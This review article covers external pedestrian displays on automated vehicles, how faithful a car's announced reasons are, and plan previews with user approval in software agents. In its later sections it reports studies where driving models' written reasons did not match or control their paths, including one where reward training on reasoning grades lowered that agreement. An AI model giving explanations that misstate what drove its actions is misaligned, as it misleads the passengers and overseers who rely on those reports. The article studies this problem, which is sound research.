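UN Regulation No 171 requires a car to flash its indicator before an automated lane change, but a pedestrian waiting to cross gets no comparable signal that a car is about to stop for her, because brake lights are at the back. Human drivers sometimes nod, wave or make eye contact. A driverless car may have nobody in the driver's seat, or somebody who isn't watching the road. Many researchers have therefore proposed *external displays*, also called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). These use lights, text, sound or projections on the outside of a vehicle to communicate with people nearby.

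There is some evidence that pedestrians would miss having a driver to make eye contact with. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Sucha and colleagues in which 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers. It also cites a study by Guéguen and colleagues in which about 68% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian who sought eye contact, compared with about 45% for one who didn't.

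According to *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), pedestrians try to connect with drivers to get them to stop and to check that the drivers have noticed them. The first reason doesn't apply to a driverless car, because staring at it won't make the software stop. But people may still want to know that the car has detected them, and a display could show this.

### Announcing a stop or telling people to cross

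Car makers were showing external displays by 2015. A Mercedes concept car projected a zebra crossing onto the road in front of a pedestrian, and a Nissan concept car displayed "after you" in its windscreen. A Google patent from the same year describes a flashing stop sign on the car's door and a robotic hand.

| Design | Example | What it tells a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Light bar | A lit strip above the windscreen grows wider | The car is about to give way, if she knows the code |
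| Text | "CROSS!" slides across the front | She should cross |
| Symbols | Small figures walk across a panel | She can cross, if she takes the figures for pedestrians |
| Eyes | Animated eyes on the front turn towards her | The car has detected her |
| Sound | A loudspeaker plays "stopping" | The car is about to stop |

The text in this table instructs the pedestrian, while the light bar and the sound announce what the car will do. Habibovic and colleagues argue for announcements over instructions because other road users may pose a danger that the car doesn't know about. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian while a motorcycle overtakes it. The message "Stopping" would still be true, but if the car displayed "Cross" and she obeyed, the motorcycle could hit and kill her.

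The eyes on the car indicate that it has detected someone, but the pedestrian still has to work out what it will do. Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018), in *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, call the first kind of information "awareness" and the car's next action "intent". Of the 20 people who tried their prototypes, 13 considered intent more important. One pointed out that even when you know a driver has seen you, you can't be sure the car will slow down.

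A signal's colour can make it unclear whether the car is announcing its own action or instructing the pedestrian. A green light on a car might mean that the pedestrian can go or that the car is about to, and one participant in a Swiss shuttle study was unsure which. The choice of colours for a new signal is also limited. Habibovic and colleagues ruled out red because rules prohibit it on the front of a vehicle, green because people associate it with traffic lights, blue because emergency vehicles use it and amber because service vehicles do. They chose a yellowish white.

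### Experiments with a light bar

The display was a one-metre strip of lights at the top of a Volvo's windscreen. In automated mode, only the middle was lit. The light spread to the sides when the car was about to give way, pulsed slowly while the car waited, and shrank back to the middle when it was about to start.

The researchers simulated an automated car by hiding the steering wheel of a right-hand-drive car and fitting a dummy wheel on the left. The person behind the dummy wheel looked at pedestrians when the car was supposedly under manual control and read a newspaper when it was supposedly driving itself.

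In the first experiment, nine people stood at the kerb and imagined they were at a zebra crossing as the car approached at about 12 km/h. The signal for giving way came on when the car was 45 metres away, about 7.5 seconds before it began to brake at 20 metres. Eight people noticed the light strip, but nobody worked out what it was for. After a short explanation, all nine understood the signals for giving way, waiting and starting, and seven understood the one for automated mode. When the strip was on, three people said they would start to cross before the car had stopped, compared with one when it was off.

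In the second experiment, 24 people crossed a lane in a parking garage and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. As the car approached, the median rating was 5 with an attentive driver, 3 with a newspaper reader and no lights, and 5 with a newspaper reader and lights. When the car was already stopped, the medians were 5, 4 and 5, respectively. The lights made no significant difference when the car drove past before the pedestrian reached the lane.

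The lights reassured people, but the experiment can't show that they helped people predict what the car would do. The car gave way whenever a pedestrian reached the lane before it had passed, so nobody had to tell a car that would stop from one that wouldn't. Some of the unease may also have come from the newspaper, since a person who seems to be neglecting the driving could be more worrying than an empty seat.

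### Lights, voices, faces and a waving hand

Mahadevan and colleagues included trials in which the vehicle didn't stop. They built four prototypes:

- a light strip and a loudspeaker on the vehicle
- a loudspeaker on the vehicle and a set of lights beside the road
- an animated face on the vehicle and a phone that vibrated when it was safe to cross
- a waving printed hand on the vehicle, lights beside the road and a spoken message on the pedestrian's phone

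Ten people tried all four with a remote-controlled Segway in a corridor, and another ten with a car in a closed part of a car park. The researchers told the second group that the two people in the car were only collecting data.

On average, participants rated every prototype above movement alone. Mahadevan and colleagues also report that participants seemed to make fewer wrong crossing decisions with displays. However, everyone did the trials without a display first, so they had more practice by the time they saw one. They also had a sheet explaining each display. One participant said that the light strip had too many colours and that she couldn't carry the sheet in real life.

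The two groups disagreed about the best prototype. Six of the ten people in the corridor chose the one with the hand, lights and phone, but some in the car park found it slow because they waited for all three signals to agree. The face with the vibrating phone was the least popular in both places.

Half of the people in the car group felt that displays reduced their responsibility for deciding when to cross. One said the car would be fully to blame if its signals led to an accident. That attitude is dangerous if a display is faulty.

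### Signals on a driverless shuttle

For *Pedestrians and Visual Signs of Intent*, Verma, Pythoud and colleagues (2019) worked with the operator of driverless shuttles in Sion, Switzerland. They designed four sets of signals for a panel of lights below the windscreen: text, moving dots, small figures from the video game *Lemmings*, and animated eyes. Swiss rules didn't allow them to test new signals on public roads, so 14 people met the shuttle at a private test site. Each group of participants saw either the dots, the figures or the eyes.

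People there liked the extra information. They found the eyes easy to understand and the dots confusing. But all the groups kept watching the shuttle as they walked in front of it, which pedestrians don't usually do once they know a driver has seen them. One person who saw the eyes wondered whether the shuttle could see people on both sides of the street at once. Eyes on a display can look in only one direction, while a vehicle's sensors may cover every direction, so the eyes may mislead pedestrians about what the vehicle has detected.

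The researchers then surveyed 350 people online. Before any explanation, each person saw one signal and chose what the shuttle was going to do.

| What the shuttle was going to do | Eyes | Text | Figures | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 45% | 29% | 19% | 62% |
| Slow to a stop | 30% | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| Stay stopped | 10% | 57% | 10% | 15% |
| Start moving | 38% | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Overall, 27% of the answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four intentions. People did worst on the signal for slowing to a stop, the one a pedestrian at a crossing most needs to understand.

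The test was harder than a real encounter in one respect, because people couldn't use the shuttle's movement as a clue. Every picture showed it stationary, even when the correct answer was that it was moving. The researchers also asked about the shuttle's behavior, while the text told pedestrians what to do. As the shuttle slowed down, the panel would show "WAIT!" Someone who obeyed would be safe, but could reasonably conclude that the shuttle was going to drive on.

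Even so, the survey is strong evidence that people can't understand most of these signals the first time they see them. People's preferences were a poor guide to how well they understood the signals. They liked text best and eyes second, but text, eyes and dots all scored between 30% and 32% overall.

### What people rely on at the kerb

All these designs assume that drivers and pedestrians signal to each other often enough for the loss of drivers' signals to matter. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* by watching 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. Observers recorded hand gestures from about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians. 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicles.

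The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They relied more on cues from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (Dey and Terken, 2017) similarly found, from video of busy traffic, that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that eye contact played no major role.

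The observations in the three cities are weaker evidence about eye contact than about gestures. Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their checklist after a pilot because observers couldn't tell when it had happened, and 27% of the pedestrians they questioned reported mutual eye contact with the driver. Nearly all the sites also had a speed limit of about 50 km/h, and drivers may signal more on slower roads, where they are easier to see and there is more to negotiate.

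A rare signal can also be important. At a rate of 4%, someone who meets ten cars a day while crossing would see about three gestures a week. If drivers wave mainly when both sides have stopped and neither knows who should go, they are waving in the encounters that would be hardest for a driverless car to resolve without a signal.

### A car with a hidden driver

In the study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car carried fake sensors and stickers identifying it as a Stanford autonomous car, but had no display for pedestrians. In 2015, the team filmed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle on the campus. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

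Nearly everyone crossed normally. Only two people clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when the driver had been told to drive more aggressively. That day the car arrived faster, stopped later and briefly started moving again just as people were about to cross. Some pedestrians hesitated, and the two who walked round the car looked for a driver to clear up the confusion.

Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that designers may not need special lights for most pedestrians. They point out that people already cross at night, when they can't see the driver. But the study didn't compare the car with one that had a display or a visible driver, so a display might still have made people quicker or more comfortable. The crosswalk was at a car park exit, where cars had to stop and pedestrians had priority. It was also on a Silicon Valley campus, where people may be unusually relaxed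 about driverless cars.

### Braking as the message

If people mostly watch the vehicle, the obvious way to announce a stop is to brake early. Mahadevan and colleagues cite work by Risto and colleagues, who found that drivers communicate by slowing down early and stopping well short of the crossing, and that pedestrians are uncomfortable when a driver does neither. Braking also has an advantage over any display, which can announce a stop that never happens. Braking is part of stopping, and once a car has slowed to walking pace it is less dangerous whatever it does next.

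Early braking is not always easy to see, though. A car travelling at 50 km/h that slows at a gentle 2 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres and 7 seconds to stop, which gives a pedestrian plenty of time to notice. But after the first second it is still doing 43 km/h, and from straight ahead that may look much like 50. Braking twice as hard would slow the car to 36 km/h in the first second, which is easier to see, but the car would stop in only 3.5 seconds, so the pedestrian would have less time to notice. A light that came on when gentle braking started, or earlier, could alert the pedestrian before the change in speed is easy to see.

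Drivers often give way without stopping, so a display that announced a full stop would sometimes be wrong. At the Leeds junction, 30% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian under observation and only 7% stopped. A driverless car that gave way by slowing would need either a signal that meant "slowing to let you pass" or no signal at all.

### Where movement is not enough

When a car is stationary, pedestrians can't use its movement to predict what it will do. In the parking garage, one person couldn't tell whether the standing car was about to accelerate, and looking at the person in the driver's seat didn't help. A light that comes on before the car starts moving would show pedestrians that it is about to move.

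A car's movement can also be misleading. A car that slows before turning at a junction may seem to be giving way to someone who is about to step into its path. Habibovic and colleagues think a display would reduce this risk by showing when the car is going to yield. That works only if pedestrians know the signal well enough to notice when it is missing. On streets where only some cars have displays, a missing signal could mean that the car won't yield or that it has no display.

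Some people find speed harder to judge than others do. Mahadevan and colleagues cite research in which older pedestrians misjudged the speed of vehicles, especially fast ones. Older people might therefore benefit most from a display, but they may also have more trouble with a complicated one. Bad weather and poor visibility make a vehicle's movement harder for everyone to read. They can also hide a display, as can bright sunshine, which made the lights on the Swiss shuttle hard to see.

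Crowds are a problem for almost every design. If a car stops for one pedestrian and shows "CROSS!", a second pedestrian at the next crossing may think the message is for her. An announcement such as "Stopping" is true for everyone who reads it, but it doesn't tell the second pedestrian where the car will stop. Eyes are supposed to pick out one person, but a participant in the car park said he couldn't tell whether they were looking at him or at someone next to him. A phone message can reach only one person, but people found the vibration easy to miss and thought they might mistake it for a text message.

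Signals become more confusing when several cars are present. Mahadevan and colleagues expect spoken messages from many vehicles to become a cacophony, and a "Cross" message from one car doesn't indicate what the car in the next lane will do. Like Habibovic and colleagues, they tested one pedestrian with one vehicle at a time, so neither study shows whether displays still help on a busy street.

On balance, the evidence supports using an external display alongside clear braking, especially when a car is stopped or moving slowly, but not as a substitute for clear braking. Even participants who were shown displays sometimes crossed before the signals had finished, because they had already learned enough from the vehicle's speed.

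### Standards and field tests

A signal that people must learn is of little use if every manufacturer uses a different one. Habibovic and colleagues called for common principles across brands, and Lee and colleagues reported in 2020 that UNECE and the standards bodies SAE and ISO had begun to discuss the subject. Lee's earlier work shows why agreement is needed. People rated the same pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving", which call for opposite responses.

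Researchers have since tested displays on real streets, using cars with hidden drivers. Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) studied displays with human features this way in *I, AV* and found preliminary support for them. Some pedestrians gestured to the car, apparently to show that they wanted to cross or to thank it, though they could see no driver. These gestures suggest that some people treat crossing as an exchange, and a display that only announces the car's action doesn't show them that the car has detected their gestures. The group tested displays with human features in the field again in *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025).

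### Signals designed by a language model

Designers have usually written each signal by hand, which limits how many situations a display can cover. In *SEE2REFINE*, Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the signals. Given a traffic situation and a message, the model writes a sequence of settings for a light bar, a pair of eyes or a mechanical arm. For the light bar, the settings specify which of 16 segments are lit and how fast they change.

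To improve the designs without paying people to rate them, the researchers used a second model that can interpret video. It watched each signal from the pedestrian's or other road user's position and guessed the message. It also rated its certainty, its trust in the vehicle and whether the signal was meant for it. The researchers then gave it the intended message, and it rated how acceptable the signal was and how well it fitted. They combined the results into one score:

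*score = certainty × similarity + targeting + trust + acceptance + consistency*

Similarity measures how close the guess came to the intended message, and consistency is the rating of fit. Over three rounds, the researchers trained the designing model to prefer signals with higher scores. The table compares the second model's scores for its signals before and after this training.

| Display | Consistency (1 to 9) | Similarity (0 to 1) |
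|---|---|---|
| Light bar | 4.76 → 6.06 | 0.38 → 0.37 |
| Eyes | 5.53 → 6.08 | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Arm | 6.36 → 6.97 | 0.41 → 0.43 |

A judge who already knew the messages found that the signals came to fit them better, but the signals became hardly any easier to interpret for a judge who, like a pedestrian on the street, didn't know the messages.

People judged the signals only at the end of the study, when eighteen participants watched videos of eyes or light bars designed by five models. The trained model's signals scored about 8% better on average than those of the small model it started from, but it ranked fourth of the five, behind the larger commercial models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the acceptability of its light-bar signals at 4.33, compared with 3.85 for the starting model and 5.31 for GPT-5. They rated qualities such as trust and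 safety but never had to say what a signal meant, so the study doesn't show whether they understood any of the designs.

A model that creates a new signal for each situation also gives pedestrians less chance to learn what its signals mean. The nine people at the Swedish kerb understood the light bar after a short explanation because it had four fixed patterns. If the pattern for giving way changed with the direction of approach or the distance, an explanation of one pattern might not help pedestrians understand another.

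## What happens when the announcement is wrong?

A pedestrian who knows what a car's signal means can act on it before the car slows down, so a wrong signal is dangerous. An announcement can go wrong in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example on the road | Is the message faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The car misidentifies something | The software takes a pedestrian for a cyclist, and the car brakes and announces a cyclist | Yes, because it reports the belief behind the braking |
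| The plan changes | The car announces a lane change, then the gap closes and it stays in its lane | Yes, at the moment the car gives it |
| The reason is false | The car announces that it is stopping for a pedestrian, but it is stopping for a red light | Only about the action |
| The message comes from software that doesn't drive | A language model receives the information that the car is braking, and guesses that a pedestrian is the cause | Only if the guess happens to be right |

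Passengers can't always tell whether a wrong announcement comes from a mistake in what the car detected or only in the wording. If a car announces a cyclist and the passenger sees a pedestrian, the car may have misidentified her, or separate software may have written the wrong word. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge where she will be in two seconds, because cyclists move faster. A mistake in the wording alone doesn't affect the driving.

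### False messages about good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how false messages affect people's opinion of a car that drives well. In an online study, 232 people watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, in which the car might brake for a pedestrian or avoid an erratic driver. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions, with identical driving but different messages on the dashboard and loudspeaker. In one scene, the true message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version named a cyclist instead, and a third also named the wrong action, merging right.

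| Rating | True message | False reason | False action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences were statistically significant. The researchers were surprised that false messages lowered confidence in the driving, even though the driving itself never changed. But viewers had only a short clip to judge the driving by, and the message seemed to show what the car had detected. If it did, lower confidence would be reasonable, because a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists may drive badly in the next scene. If separate software wrote the message, viewers would be losing confidence in the driving because of an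 unrelated mistake.

Confidence was also about 0.45 points lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash than when it would have been harmless.

Each viewer saw the same scene with all three messages, which made the accuracy of the message an obvious thing to judge and may have exaggerated the effect. After the experiment, viewers trusted autonomous vehicles in general about as much as before, but felt they understood such vehicles' decisions less well.

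The messages came at the time of the action, so the experiment doesn't show what a false advance announcement would do. Announcing the wrong action would probably be worse in advance, because a passenger who hears "Merging right" and prepares for a sideways movement is badly placed for a sudden stop.

### Specific messages and vague ones

A designer can avoid many errors by making announcements less specific. "Vehicle ahead" is true whether the vehicle is a car or a van. In *A transparency paradox?* (2025), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared vague and specific messages in a virtual-reality simulator. Their 39 passengers each took three rides of about four minutes in a car that always drove correctly.

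On one ride the messages called pedestrians "road users" and traffic lights "traffic signs", without giving the light's colour. The other two rides used specific messages, which exposed any mistakes in what the car had detected. One of these rides had a single wrong message out of 22, which called a car a van. The other had 12 wrong messages out of 24, including one that said the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green. Passengers pressed a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

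| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious, and pressed the button more often, when half the specific messages were wrong than when only one was. Vague messages and mostly correct specific ones did about equally well on these three measures. The published results don't support the claim in the 2024 preprint's abstract that vague messages made passengers feel less safe. Each kind of message had its own route through the simulated town, so differences between the routes may have influenced the ratings.

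Passengers disagreed about vague messages. One felt that general words such as "vehicle" showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were correct. Another wanted to hear whether the traffic light was red or green, and six comments called the vague messages unintelligible.

The vague messages would have sounded the same whether the software had misidentified half the objects or none. They can keep passengers calm even in an unreliable car, where calibrated trust would be low. Specific messages reveal mistakes, including those that make no difference, like all the mistakes in this experiment. A passenger can't do anything useful with the news that the car has mistaken another car for a van, but a supervising driver should know if the software can't read traffic lights.

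A partial solution is to make a message only as specific as the software's certainty allows. If the software has detected someone but can't classify her as a pedestrian or a cyclist, "Someone is crossing" is accurate, and it is specific enough if the car would stop for either. "Traffic sign" is a worse message for a red light because it omits the colour, which the passenger could check. But neither matching words to certainty nor displaying uncertainty helps when the software is wrong with high confidence.

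### A signal that had always been right

A false message can lead a pedestrian to step in front of a car, whereas the passengers in these experiments could only disapprove of it. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, studied this risk in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, where people walked across a projected street.

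Sixty people each encountered a car 50 times as it came round a corner at about 48 km/h. A band of white light on the car pulsed to signal that it would give way. The researchers explained the light beforehand. Sometimes the car gave way without the light or drove straight past, so people had a reason to watch its movement too. For one group, the light normally came on a second before the car started to brake, and for the other, a second after.

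The light was right in the first 36 encounters. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept the same speed and reached the pedestrian in less than three seconds. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road as the car passed. This had happened in only 4 of the 636 earlier encounters where the car drove past without a light. The comparison leaves out seven participants who had often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, but it is strong evidence that the light led people to enter the road.

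*Overtrust* is the usual term for trust that exceeds what a system can do. According to *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, it can lead pedestrians to pay too little attention to the vehicle's movement. In the Leeds experiment, trust in the car dropped to about 2 out of 10 when the light failed, then mostly recovered as soon as the light worked again.

After 12 more normal encounters, the light failed a second time. Nobody in the early-light group was on the road when the car passed, compared with 5 of the 25 people in the late-light group. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous, because it encouraged people to cross sooner. They suggest that people who were used to the early light had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing down, while the late light left too little time to check and still benefit from it. This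 is uncertain, since both groups stepped out later after the first failure, but it suggests that announcing an action before it begins has a further advantage, because people have a chance to compare the announcement with the action.

People might be more cautious in real traffic than in a simulator, where the car can't hurt them. Or they might be less cautious, because a good display could work thousands of times before it failed.

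Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a pedestrian could have the same experience even when nothing is faulty, if the car turns on its light band for someone further down the road.

### When the plan changes

None of these experiments tested a car that announced an action, changed its plan and then corrected the announcement. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a paper about cars that talk with their drivers, Feng (2026) argues that statements such as "I will yield" and "you can continue reading" create commitments. The first is about what the car will do, and the second tells the driver that she doesn't need to watch the road. Feng also warns that rewording a message can change how much certainty or permission it implies. For example, a language model might shorten "I plan to change lanes if the gap stays open" to "I'm changing lanes", which leaves out the condition.

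The harm from a changed plan depends on what the person has done since the announcement. A passenger who expects a lane change loses little if the car stays in its lane, especially if the car announces the cancellation. But a pedestrian may step off the kerb within a second of learning that the car will stop. If the planner then calculates that the car could pass just ahead of her, the car should still stop.

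An announcement sometimes has to constrain the plan. A planner that keeps recalculating the best path gives no weight to an earlier one unless its designers add a penalty for departing from what the car has announced. The penalty could be small for a message to a passenger and very large for a message to a pedestrian. The car would still have to depart from the announced plan in an emergency, so it would need a quick way to withdraw the message, such as a horn.

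### Where the words come from

If a screen draws the planned path directly from the planner's output, the drawing is faithful because the car's steering and speed control follow the same data. A sentence that gives a reason may be wrong, because the software that picks out the cause may have had no part in the decision.

In Braoui and colleagues' simulated car, the language models that write the explanations are separate from the neural network that chooses the speed. The network's input is eight numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the next traffic light. To train the network to stop in the right place, the researchers put an imaginary vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or they detected a pedestrian. The network may therefore have learned to brake for a vehicle ahead, while the language model tells the passenger that the car is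 stopping for a red light. That message is still useful, since the imaginary vehicle is there because of the light, but it is not evidence that the network uses the light's colour.

The messages in the simulator study by Omeiza and colleagues also came from separate software. A model made of decision trees predicted what the car would do. If the prediction was right, the software identified the facts that had most influenced one tree's prediction and put them into a sentence. If it was wrong, fixed rules supplied the reason. Even when the prediction was right, the tree's prediction may have depended on different facts from the car's decision.

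### Driving models that write their reasons first

In some recent systems, one model writes a reason and then produces the path. These *vision-language-action models* are neural networks that take in camera images and generate both text and movement. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that takes in images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model writes a short text, for example that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for the text.

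The model outputs a reason as text before the car moves, but the part that generates the path also receives the images and the motion record. It could therefore produce a good path without using the text, in which case the text would not explain the path.

Nvidia's researchers checked whether the text and the path agreed. Software converted the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", inferred the car's intended actions from the text, and compared the two using fixed rules. A pair scored 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either didn't or if the software couldn't interpret the text.

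The model first learned by imitating example drives and the reasons that came with them. The researchers then trained it further with rewards. A second AI model graded its explanations from 0 to 5 for how well they matched a reference explanation. The table shows the effect of rewarding different things.

| Training | Grade for reasoning (0 to 5) | Agreement between text and path (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
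| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

In *Alpamayo-R1*, extra training that rewarded only the reasoning made the explanations much better, but they matched the car's path less often. The model that graded each explanation compared it with a reference explanation and ignored the path. A company that judged its announcements by how sensible they sounded could make the same mistake. In an example from before the extra training, the explanation was that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path had it stopping halfway and never starting again.

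Rewarding agreement between the text and the path raised the score to 0.85, so about one text in seven still didn't match the path or couldn't be interpreted. The score also covers only the stated action, not the reason given for it. If the text says the car is braking for a pedestrian and the path shows it braking, the two agree, even if the model was responding to a red light.

### Why agreement isn't enough

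Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the text had any effect on the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, explains that some models generate both from the same visual information, without the path depending on the text. Suppose a passenger calls out "Red light!" every time he sees one, and the driver always brakes. His words agree with her driving, but she would have braked without them.

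Better driving also doesn't prove that a model's written reasons reflect how it decides. On difficult scenes, the paths from Nvidia's model were about 12% closer to a human driver's than those from a version trained without reasons. But learning to write reasons may have taught the model to notice more in the images, whether or not it uses the text while driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually decides. In their evaluation with human judges, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. They treat agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Their training method scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than training for agreement, and 18% higher than training for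 accurate paths.

A more direct method is to change the text and see whether the path changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports this test on two models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in Nvidia's series. The researchers inserted texts calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were almost identical whenever the model had either the images or the record of the car's motion. Removing the text but keeping the images and motion record also made little difference. The text had a small effect on OpenREAD's path when the images were removed, and no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path in any version of the test. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that these models produce the text alongside the path and that the text doesn't guide the path.

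Part of this result may be good for safety. If the text wrongly describes the crosswalk as empty, a car should still stop for a pedestrian who is visible in the images. But then the text can't serve as proof of why the car stopped.

The result doesn't show that the reasons in the text are false. A text could have no influence on the path and still correctly report what the model is responding to, just as a path drawn on a passenger's screen is faithful even though it doesn't steer the car. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change what is on the road as well as the words.

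### Changing the words and changing the road

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses both kinds of test. It alters the text to see whether the path changes. It also removes from the images an object that the model's reasoning identified, then has the model generate a new text and path. The survey of driving models adds that researchers should also make irrelevant changes to the text, which should not affect the path. Without this check, a model that reacts to any unusual wording might seem to be following its reasons.

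Suppose a car announces in text that it is stopping for a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The table shows how these tests would apply, along with a matching check on an object the text doesn't mention.

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Replace the text with "The crosswalk is clear" | The path no longer stops, if the text controls it |
| Reword the text without changing its meaning | The path stays the same |
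| Remove the pedestrian from the images | The stop and the stated reason both disappear, if she was the only reason |
| Remove a parked lorry that the text doesn't mention | The path and the stated reason stay the same |

If the car still stops without the pedestrian, the stated reason may be false, or the traffic light may also be red, with either one enough to stop the car. In the second case, removing only one would make it seem irrelevant, so researchers would have to remove each separately and then both together. If the car drives on only when both are gone, each was a sufficient reason, and a message that mentioned only the pedestrian would be true but incomplete.

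A car whose planner uses a list of detected objects could run a check like this before giving its reason. It could delete the pedestrian from a copy of the list, recalculate the path and name her as the reason only if the stop disappeared. With a network that goes straight from images to a path, the software would first have to produce a convincing picture of the street without her, which is harder to do in the time available. Developers may therefore have to test such a network in advance on many recorded scenes. That would show how often its stated reasons are right, but a passenger would still not know whether the reason on the screen was correct.

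## Do plan previews work for software agents?

A *software agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking on web pages, editing files or deleting email. One task can take minutes or hours. Many agents show the user what they intend to do and start only when the user agrees. This gives the user time to check the plan, whereas nobody in a car has time to check the reasons a driving model writes a fraction of a second before the car moves.

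Some agents show a plan for the whole task. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the "plan mode" in coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the existing code, then lists the files it intends to change and how, and the developer can request revisions before the agent edits anything. Agents can also ask for approval just before a single step, though the request may contain very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products show only "Allow this action?", while Claude Code by default shows the command it is about to run.

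### What a user of Magentic-UI sees

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, uses both methods (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The system asks a question if the user's request seems unclear, then shows a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the component that will carry it out. If the user asks for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on a topic, for example, the first step is to search for the papers and the second is to put their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into a file.

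The user can rewrite the steps, type a comment or ask for a new plan. The agent begins only after the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". A progress bar then tracks the steps, and a panel shows the agent's web browser, with an animation that previews each action. The user can pause the agent or take over the browser at any time. If the agent needs a new plan partway through, it asks the user to approve that too.

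A separate check runs before every action. The developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks the user before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second language model judges whether the agent should ask.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Several edited the plans to add their preferences, but three were disappointed that the agent ignored their changes. Four said it followed its plans faithfully. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though people did want to approve payments. One participant was "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them. The study shows what people liked about previews, but it didn't test whether they could recognise a bad plan.

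### Can people tell a bad plan from a good one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early language model, with 248 people on six simulated everyday tasks. Half the participants could edit the assistant's plan, and the rest had to use it as it was. Half of each group could also check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

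Three of the original plans were sound and three had flaws. One flawed plan put the two currency exchanges the user wanted into one step. The assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it would make only one exchange. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the group that could neither edit plans nor correct actions.

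| Task | Original plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so a flaw made almost no difference to trust. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about half the time in every group, including the two that could edit.

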